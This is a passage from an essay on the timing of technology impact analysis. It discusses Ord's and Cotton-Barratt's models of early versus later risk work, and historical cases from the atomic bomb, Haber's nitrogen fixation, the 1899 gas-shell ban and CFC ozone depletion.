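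The forecast record and the speed of institutions affect q, because the theory has to arrive early enough for people to act on what they learn from it. V depends on whether anyone would use the analysis and how much damage they could prevent. The model gives V the same value early and late, but the control dilemma implies that V falls as people come to depend on a technology. If a late success were worth only 60, waiting would be worth 43q, and early work alone would be worth more whenever q was below about 0.35.

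The model also assumes that people can tell whether the early attempt succeeded. If they wrongly believe it did, they may not try again when the theory arrives. The model treats the two attempts as independent, although analysts who can't answer a question now may not be able to answer it later either. It also leaves out the main point of the parallel view, that early work can improve the theory or help people use it. If the early attempt raised b to 0.9, doing both at q = 0.5 would beat waiting by 11.5 instead of 7.5. Work on the theory could also help engineers build the technology sooner, leaving less time to use the theory.

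### Which work to do first

The model treats early analysis as a single kind of work, but some kinds are much more useful early than others. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The main reason to delay is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will be like and what would help. Ord called this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind was the problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

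Three kinds of work are more valuable early. Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right problems, and a change of direction helps more the sooner it comes. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence, which people can use for longer if they gain them early. Growth means using work now to get more work later, for example by persuading others to join. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. By contrast, early research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. These figures are guesses, but they are so far apart that they could be quite inaccurate without changing which work is more valuable early.

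This gives some support to the theory-first view when it comes to detailed predictions, such as which jobs a particular AI design will replace. But broad impact analysis can be a form of course setting, because it can show which problems matter and what a theory would need to explain. Nearsightedness also affects theorists, as the example of AIXI shows. However, Ord noted that some research has to go through many stages in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. This may be a reason to start on a theory early, although Ord was less sure of this point than of the others.

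Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more specific work early. If AI comes soon, only the few people working now can prepare for it, whereas many more will have worked on the problem if it comes late. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, doubling the total effort from 10 to 20 years of work adds about the same chance of solving it as doubling it from 100 to 200. One extra year therefore adds about ten times as much to that chance when the total is 10 years as when it is 100.

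Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work for scenarios in which AI arrives within 20 years with work for scenarios in which it takes 20 to 70. The relative value is the product of three ratios:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here S stands for soon and L for later, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total amount of work people will do on it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. The product of these estimates is 3.3, so by these estimates work for the early scenarios was about 3.3 times as valuable as work for the later ones, even though the early scenarios were much less likely.

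In a second model, which assumed that extra work now would attract more work in future, work for the later scenarios was about one and a half times as valuable. Multiplying the lowest estimates of the three ratios gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt reasonably concluded that both kinds of work were worth doing and only weakly favoured more attention to the early scenarios. Ord later accepted that the argument was a major reason to do some specific work early.

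If Cotton-Barratt's argument is applied to the order of research, early impact analysis matters most where AI arrives before its theory, because people would then have no later analysis to rely on. In the worked example, early work adds 13.5 when q is 0.1 but only 1.5 when q is 0.9. But the argument is also a reason to prefer quick, partial theories of the systems companies are building now to a complete theory that might take decades.

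Ord's original advice assumed that human-level AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in 2026, reports that Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is now 2038, though Ord cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to delay than it was in 2014, since the technology is closer and researchers can study capable systems directly. There is also less time for a new movement to grow or for students to finish their training. But *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that work that takes many years may still be useful if AI comes late. Ord therefore wants governments to prepare for AI that arrives soon and also start on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

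## Nuclear physics from radium to the bomb

Nobody knows how often early analysis succeeds, and the 20 per cent in the worked example was only an assumption. Past attempts can at least show what people got right and wrong. Nuclear weapons are among the best-documented cases, because people discussed them in public for about four decades before anyone knew how to make one. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats their history only as a source of hints about newer technologies such as AI.

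### The energy without the mechanism

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself warmer than its surroundings. A gram of it gives off about 100 calories an hour, and a radium atom lasts about 2,300 years on average, so the gram will eventually release about two billion calories. That is roughly two million times the energy in a gram of TNT. Scientists could calculate this without knowing why atoms decay, but they had no way to make atoms release the energy faster.

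In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that was perhaps only waiting for a suitable detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, credit Soddy with the first public warning about the new science. He expanded on the subject in six popular lectures in Glasgow in 1908, which he published the next year as *The Interpretation of Radium*.

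In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future* (1912), Soddy argued that if people learned to turn one element into another, the energy would matter far more than the products, and that making gold from silver would probably be financially ruinous. He assumed that heavier elements generally contain more energy. He was right about gold, but the assumption fails for hydrogen, which releases energy when it fuses into heavier elements. By 1915 he was suggesting that a pound of matter might equal 150 tons of dynamite, and that people would therefore have to learn to live without war.

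H. G. Wells turned this into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914), in which countries fight with "atomic bombs" and then form a world government to control them. A Scientific American review, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), traced the bomb to Soddy's book. Wells imagined the bomb as accelerated radioactive decay, so his bombs burn indefinitely and leave battlefields uninhabitable. Real bombs work differently, but he was right that such weapons would make people think seriously about international control. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, Winston Churchill alluded to Wells's weapon in a popular article in 1927 and wrote about nuclear energy again in 1931.

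Physicists meanwhile found a second way to calculate the energy. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032 units and a helium atom weighs about 4, so if hydrogen turned into helium, about 0.8 per cent of the mass would become energy. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that this process keeps the stars hot. In 1922 Francis Aston, whose measurements had supplied the weights, said that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He mentioned that such a reaction might spread to all the water on earth, but thought the possibility too remote to take seriously.

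Rutherford was even calmer. He told a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate on a large scale, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In 1972, French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon had in fact sustained a nuclear chain reaction about two billion years earlier, without exploding. Rutherford's argument was sensible, and he was right that the planet was safe from accidents of this kind, but the planet's age did not show that people would never release the energy.

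In 1932 James Chadwick identified the neutron, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit their targets that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford therefore said in 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. He was right about the means and knowledge of 1933. Ord quotes a blunter version without the qualification, and notes that Rutherford repeated the claim until his death in 1937, although he had privately warned a minister that nuclear energy might one day be decisive in war. Ord concludes that an eminent scientist's dismissal of an idea is weaker evidence than it seems.

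### A patent on an unknown reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, who had recently fled Germany for London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and found it irritating. He soon thought of a way Rutherford might be wrong. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another reaction, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings, one reaction would have become about a million billion billion.

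Szilárd did not know of any element that behaved like this, but he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. The historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent on Restricted Data, a blog about nuclear secrecy. In Szilárd's main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, and each reaction leads to only one more, so the reactions do not multiply. The example also depends on unstable pairs of neutrons. In another example, beryllium does release two neutrons for one, but the reaction uses up energy instead of producing it. An earlier claim named uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilárd removed it.

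Szilárd was also planning to search in the wrong place. In *Leo Szilard*, Hargittai mentions beryllium and iodine as candidates and says that Szilárd had no money for a systematic search. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein tells the researcher Katja Grace that Szilárd wanted to start with iridium, which is 15 places before uranium in the periodic table. He also points out that Enrico Fermi's team in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons. Fermi was causing fission without realising it, because physicists expected a nucleus to lose only a particle or two. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but hardly anyone took notice.

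The War Office refused to keep Szilárd's patent secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts that he had more success with the Admiralty in February 1936, after explaining that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". He correctly predicted such bombs even though he was wrong about nearly every step that would lead to them.

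Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilárd at the time, since his scheme needed a phenomenon that nobody had observed. This is a fair judgement of what the Admiralty could have done with the patent. Szilárd was reasoning from "if" to "then", which Alfred Nordmann objects to, but in this case the "if" came true within five years. Szilárd could claim that a suitable element would make a bomb possible without knowing about fission, but nobody could tell from that claim when to act or which element to study.

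### Fission and the attempt at secrecy

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting. Physicists now knew the mechanism, but they did not know how many neutrons each fission released or whether a bomb would be practical.

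Badash and colleagues found that 40 years of public discussion had not prepared scientists for fission. Its discovery came as a shock, and in 1939 few of them thought hard about what it would mean for morality or international relations, even though the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge. Many assumed that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. This is some evidence against the early-analysis view, because talk alone seems to have achieved little. But Szilárd, who had spent five years working on the problem, was much better prepared.

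Leo Szilárd asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to find out what Fermi thought of the danger of a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Szilárd later recalled that both he and Fermi were trying to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilárd took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They agreed about the physics, and a better theory would not have settled which kind of caution to adopt.

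In early 1939 Szilárd began asking physicists not to publish anything that might help Germany. When he met Fermi and Edward Teller in New York to discuss their own papers, he and Teller favored secrecy. Fermi opposed it but accepted the majority's decision. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not agree to secrecy, and his team published two papers in *Nature*. In the second, on 22 April, they estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The modern figure is about 2.5, but any number well above one made a chain reaction look possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project soon followed.

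Joliot-Curie probably hastened this rather than caused it. Ord notes that after the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Other physicists could see the next step too, so silence from one laboratory would not have kept the secret for long.

Szilárd had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for use in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet scientists did publish a correct figure in a prominent journal, but the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Secrecy could also reveal that there was something to hide. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because famous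 names had vanished from the journals.

Szilárd also helped write the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a small committee. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, an official at its first meeting offered $6,000 for graphite. The money had still not arrived by the spring of 1940, so Szilárd, the leading advocate of secrecy, drafted another letter for Einstein in which he threatened to publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. The threat, which The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls political blackmail, succeeded.

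Hargittai writes that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference, and the sequence of events supports him. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible. The chairman of the American committee filed the report away, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. American scientists and officials pushed for a large programme only after his visit. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the three years after Roosevelt received the letter, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

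Katja Grace assessed all these efforts in a 2015 study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarized the main findings in *New report*. Szilárd was right that a chain reaction could work, that it would allow bombs thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and that these might matter in a war with Germany. It is unclear whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, but it did neither. His campaign for secrecy kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but the committee it led to does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. On this evidence, Szilárd did best when he needed only the cooperation of other physicists, who could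 check his reasoning.

### How accurate the theory had to be

A small piece of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that can is called the critical mass. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch, then in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with a large amount of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass the year before but had not put numbers into it. The two men now put in rough guesses and got about 600 grams for the critical mass.

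The modern value for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed (2025) explains in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that they had overestimated how readily neutrons split the nuclei. Because the mass of a ball increases with the cube of its width, the true critical mass is a ball only about four times as wide as the one they imagined.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls argued to the British government that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from an atomic bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. It would be too late to start once Germany was known to have the weapon, so they wanted Britain to begin work quickly, even if it never intended to attack anyone. They also warned that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain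 to use.

They acknowledged that most of their argument relied on well-established physics, but that their figure for the critical mass depended on "certain theoretical ideas which have not been positively confirmed". If the true figure was larger, a bomb would be harder to make. They recommended separating a small amount of uranium-235 to settle the question, and doing other experiments in the meantime.

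*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the estimates that followed:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | The British committee | 9 kg (most likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | A US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2 to 100 kg |
| March 1943 | Los Alamos | about 60 kg |

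The case for starting work still held after these changes because it depended on whether a bomb needed kilograms or tons, not on the exact number of kilograms. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of 44 tons of uranium, which no aircraft of the time could have carried. At the end of the war, American factories were producing enough uranium-235 for one bomb about every two months, and at that rate 44 tons would have taken well over a century. At 46 kilograms, a bomb was very expensive but possible, and Britain had good reason to worry about Germany. The top of the American committee's range was 50 times the bottom, but every figure in it led to the same decision.

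Frisch and Peierls were also lucky. If they had been wrong by the same factor in the other direction, they would have calculated about three and a half tons and might never have written to the government. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, seems to have made such an overestimate at times. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) shows that he gave figures ranging from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions. When he heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe it was a nuclear bomb, because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. But a 1942 report to the German army, probably based on his work, put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. Germany therefore had a good enough estimate, at least on paper, and still did not launch a large programme.

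Conclusions that depended more closely on the numbers were inaccurate. Frisch and Peierls thought that separating the uranium might take only several months in the best case, in a plant too small to attract attention, but the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The British committee of 1941 put the cost of a plant that could make ten bombs a year at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, expected the whole project to cost $400 million and to produce bombs by early 1945. It cost about $2 billion, and the first test was in July 1945. These estimates were accurate enough for deciding whether to investigate the bomb, but not for deciding whether Britain could afford to build it alone.

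The most serious mistake was overestimating Germany's progress toward a bomb. Many scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany never came close. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known this. He could not have learned it from even a perfect theory of fission. Spies might have discovered it, but Britain and the United States made little effort to spy on the German project until late in the war, which Ord finds puzzling.

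### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on earth. It might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

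The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei would react at such temperatures. They got round this by calculating an upper bound, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in a report in 1946. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Let L(T) be the rate of loss at temperature T, mostly through radiation, and let G(T) be the unknown rate of gain. They chose a rate, Gmax(T), that was higher than they thought the real one could possibly be, and compared it with the loss:

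If L(T) > Gmax(T) at every temperature, then L(T) > G(T) as well, and the reaction dies out.

They found that the losses always exceeded the exaggerated gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains at its smallest, which occurred at a temperature far beyond what the bombs then planned could reach. As with Carnot's limit on steam engines, nobody had to know the true value of the uncertain quantity, only that it could not be too large.

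Konopinski had convinced his colleagues before the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how Fermi nevertheless took joking bets, hours before the explosion, on whether it would destroy the world. A figure of three in a million has since circulated as the estimated risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent accepts that the analysis fairly definitively refuted the danger, but finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. An upper bound of this kind shows that something will not happen if the assumptions are right, but it does not give the probability that they are wrong.

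Ord also points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review and that the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with three times the energy they had predicted, because they had assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. They made this mistake even though they knew more by then and had spent longer on the calculation. A bound is safer than such a prediction, because a mistake matters only if it is in the wrong direction and larger than the margin. But a bound can fail in the same way if the calculation leaves out a reaction. Ord suggests that the project could have had a second team work on the problem independently, or appointed a group to make the strongest case against going ahead, neither of which would have required new physics.

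### Who decided

By 1941 the scientists who knew most about the bomb had no official part in deciding what to do with it. Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because politicians spent little time on the subject and much of the best thinking came from scientists anyway.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to get round the restriction. In 1944 he urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt seemed to agree, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. That September the two leaders signed a secret note rejecting Bohr's proposal and asking for him to be watched. Churchill had known about atomic bombs from Wells for at least 17 years, but he did not share Wells's belief that they required international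 government.

In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck, with Szilárd among its members, wrote the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely and an international agreement harder to reach. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They also asked the government to recognise the political problems "in all their gravity" and to have people study them. Szilárd also sent President Harry Truman a petition that he and 69 others had signed, but it never reached Truman.

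The scientists disagreed, however. Fermi, Oppenheimer, Compton and Ernest Lawrence looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, but reluctantly concluded that there was none. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, eight weeks after the Franck Report.

The warning about an arms race proved correct. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* says that most experts expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb, but that Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, disagreed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four years, in August 1949. Spies had shortened the work by perhaps one or two years. Ord infers from the speed of these leaks that whoever leads in a technology may have little time at the end to make it safe, so people should work on controlling it while it is being developed.

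Governments briefly considered giving up the weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from Oppenheimer, drew up a plan in March 1946 for an international authority that would own uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations, under which no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the weapon and destroying existing bombs first. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

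Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure "overdetermined". The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, so better analysis would probably not have saved the plan. But they also find it striking that such a radical proposal became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. It got that far partly because scientists had been working on the idea since 1944.

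Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a harsher lesson in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. They conclude that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco, *Linkpost*, 2022), because Szilárd and Bohr had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders, who still ignored them. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. A reader replied that Szilárd and Bohr had attempted something unusually hard, and that experts on building a bomb had no special authority on whether to use it.

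The strong version also overlooks the scientists' successes. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum started the British programme, even though officials barred them, as refugees, from the committee it had brought about. Oliphant helped to start the American programme despite having no authority in Washington. Scientists had great influence when they told governments how to gain an advantage, but very little when they asked them to give one up. Timing made this worse, much as Collingridge's control dilemma would suggest. In 1934 Szilárd could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, so officials had little reason to listen. In May 1945 he went to see James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, who told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

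## Four cases from chemistry

Leo Szilárd imagined a reaction and worried about what it would do to the world. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes had instead worked out what the world was going to need and asked other chemists to find a reaction that would provide it.

### Nitrogen from the air

Crookes, in *Address of the President before the British Association*, calculated that 516.5 million people lived on wheat bread and that their number was growing by more than six million a year. He estimated that wheat-growing countries could add at most about 100 million acres. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the extra land would feed the extra people until 1931, after which wheat would run short unless yields rose.

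People already knew how to make an acre produce more. At Rothamsted, an experimental farm north of London, a field without manure had yielded 11.9 bushels an acre over 13 years. With 560 pounds of nitrate of soda an acre, and some other minerals, it yielded 36.4. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate. To raise the average yield to 20 bushels on the world's 163 million acres of wheat, farmers would need

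(20 − 12.7) × 22.86 lb × 163 million ≈ 12 million tons a year

The only large source was a desert in northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. Crookes estimated that at the higher rate the deposits would last no more than four years.

Most of the air is nitrogen, but wheat can use nitrogen only when it has been "fixed", or combined with other elements. Chemists could fix a little by passing an electric current through air, and Crookes thought that cheap power from Niagara Falls might make nitrate for £5 a ton, when Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. He called the fixation of nitrogen "one of the great discoveries awaiting the ingenuity of chemists".

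A Norwegian company was selling nitrate made with electric arcs by 1907, but the method that won was one Crookes had not mentioned. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, describes how the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat, so low temperatures favour ammonia but make the reaction far too slow. Higher temperatures speed it up but also break the ammonia apart. Haber got only a trace of ammonia at normal pressure, and in 1905 he still thought electric arcs more promising. Then the physical chemist Walther Nernst used a new theorem to calculate what the yield should be and attacked Haber's figures. This spurred Haber to try high pressure, which favours ammonia because four volumes of gas turn into two. He calculated a yield of about 8 per cent at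 600 °C and 200 atmospheres, and in July 1909 he and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated a working apparatus to the chemical company BASF. Theory was less help in choosing a catalyst to speed up the reaction. BASF's chemists ran more than 2,000 tests before they settled on iron with small additions, and the company opened its first ammonia factory in 1913.

Crookes deserves only part of the credit for this. Worries about the Chilean deposits and Chile's monopoly were already common. Two German chemists had begun work on a rival process in 1895 because gold miners needed cyanide, and Haber took up the subject in 1904 at the request of two Viennese industrialists. But Crookes's warning was widely publicised, and it gave chemists a target quantity and price.

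The forecast itself was wrong. *The World Wheat Situation, 1930-31* (1931), a review of the crop year, recorded a larger harvest outside Russia than in any earlier year except 1928, and prices were falling. Russell, in *Machine Age Spoils a Prophecy*, pointed out that farmers were in distress because of a surplus. According to *Debt to Science*, a newspaper report from 1930, the British Association's new president credited scientists with saving the world from a wheat famine. This gave them too much credit, because synthetic fertiliser had so far done little for wheat. Farmers had mostly increased production by planting more land. Canadians were sowing about 25 million acres by 1930, although Crookes had thought people exaggerated Canada's promise.

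Crookes had the date wrong by decades, but his argument for fixing nitrogen still held because it depended only on two facts that did not change, that farmland is limited and that every extra bushel takes nitrogen. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimates that nitrogen from Haber's process was feeding 44 per cent of humanity by 2000 and 48 per cent by 2008.

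Crookes mentioned that without fixed nitrogen there would be no gunpowder, but he did not ask what armies would do with an unlimited supply. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald came closer to that question in 1903, when he wrote that a country cut off from Chilean nitrate would be almost unable to fight. Germany was cut off from December 1914, after the British navy won a battle off the Falkland Islands. German companies turned to the new processes, and in May 1915 BASF began to make nitric acid for explosives from its ammonia. By 1918 its two ammonia plants were producing 650 tons a day.

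Erisman links Haber's process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the wars of the 20th century. That figure covers nearly everyone those wars killed, even though the Allies fought the First World War largely with Chilean nitrate. It is therefore a poor guide to how many people would have lived if Haber had failed. The environmental damage is easier to attribute. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of Haber's nitrogen, and people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen. Much of the rest polluted air and water. Crookes had hardly considered the consequences of fixing nitrogen when he analysed what would happen if chemists failed to do it.

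### A ban on gas shells

In July 1899, diplomats at a peace conference in The Hague tried to ban gas shells, which no army was using. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC), countries agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Chemists had known since the 18th century that chlorine chokes people, and it was easy to imagine putting such a gas in a shell.

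The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to support the ban, using an argument that a supporter of the theory-first view could have used. He said that no such shell was in practical use, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether it was decisive in battle or crueller than other weapons. He was right that they didn't know, but their ignorance also made agreement easier, since no general had to give up a weapon he relied on. Germany and France accepted the ban, and Britain joined in 1907.

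On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry about 150 tons of the gas into the Allied trenches. By most estimates it killed at least a thousand men. Haber had organised the attack. German defenders of the operation argued that it was legal because the Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and the chlorine had been released from cylinders.

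The rule's wording gave Germany an excuse, and Germany had found another in the words "sole object" some months earlier, when it fired shells that contained both an irritant and an explosive or shrapnel. But the rule also failed in the case it did cover. From 1916 both sides fired shells filled with lethal gas, and by the end of the war artillery was delivering most of the gas. The change of mechanism therefore can't fully explain why the rule failed, although people sometimes take the case as proof that a rule tied to one mechanism fails when the mechanism changes.

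A broader rule was also in force, a customary ban on poison and on materials that cause unnecessary suffering. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the declaration applied this ban to one weapon, and the same conference wrote it into its general regulations on land warfare. On an ordinary reading, a cloud of chlorine breaks both parts of the ban, whatever container it comes from. The belligerents ignored the broad rule as readily as the narrow one. Haber defended gas by saying that death was death, however it was inflicted, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Fritz Haber*. A better definition of a gas weapon would not have answered that argument.

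The declaration had more serious weaknesses than its wording. It gave no one the power to inspect or punish, and it lapsed as soon as a country that had not joined entered the war, as the United States did in 1917. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", without mentioning projectiles, but Italy still used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later. In the Second World War, the armies in Europe kept large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle, mainly because each side feared retaliation. Broad wording removes an excuse for breaking a ban, which is useful when nobody knows what form a new technology will take, but it does not give countries a reason to comply.

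### Predicting the loss of ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for industrial use because they do not burn, are not poisonous and react with hardly anything. Companies put them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had found traces of them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the CFCs eventually went. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, they argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy them. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break off chlorine atoms. Each atom could then attack ozone, the form of oxygen that protects life on the ground from that light:

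Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy thousands of ozone molecules. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says Molina and Rowland predicted a loss of 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone layer over the next hundred years.

Nobody had observed any ozone loss. Molina and Rowland reasoned from laboratory chemistry and figures for CFC emissions, much as an exploratory engineer reasons from known laws to a machine nobody has built. Other scientists had already studied a similar cycle in which the exhaust of supersonic aircraft would destroy ozone. WMO's *Model Predictions*, part of a 1985 international assessment, lists other suspected threats, including nitrous oxide from soils treated with nitrogen fertiliser.

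The US National Academy of Sciences then tried to estimate how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy if people kept releasing them. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, gives its first two figures, and NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gives the next two:

| Year of the Academy's report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
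|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The basic cycle was the same in all four reports. The estimates changed because chemists kept measuring other reactions that control how much chlorine is free to join it. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In 1976 Rowland and Molina showed that chlorine nitrate lasts longer than assumed, which lowered the estimate. The next year, other chemists found that a reaction producing hydroxyl was far faster than previously thought. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the estimate more than doubled. Around 1980, further measurements pointed to less hydroxyl, and the estimate fell again. By 1984, Reason reports, the Academy thought that the total amount of ozone might even increase.

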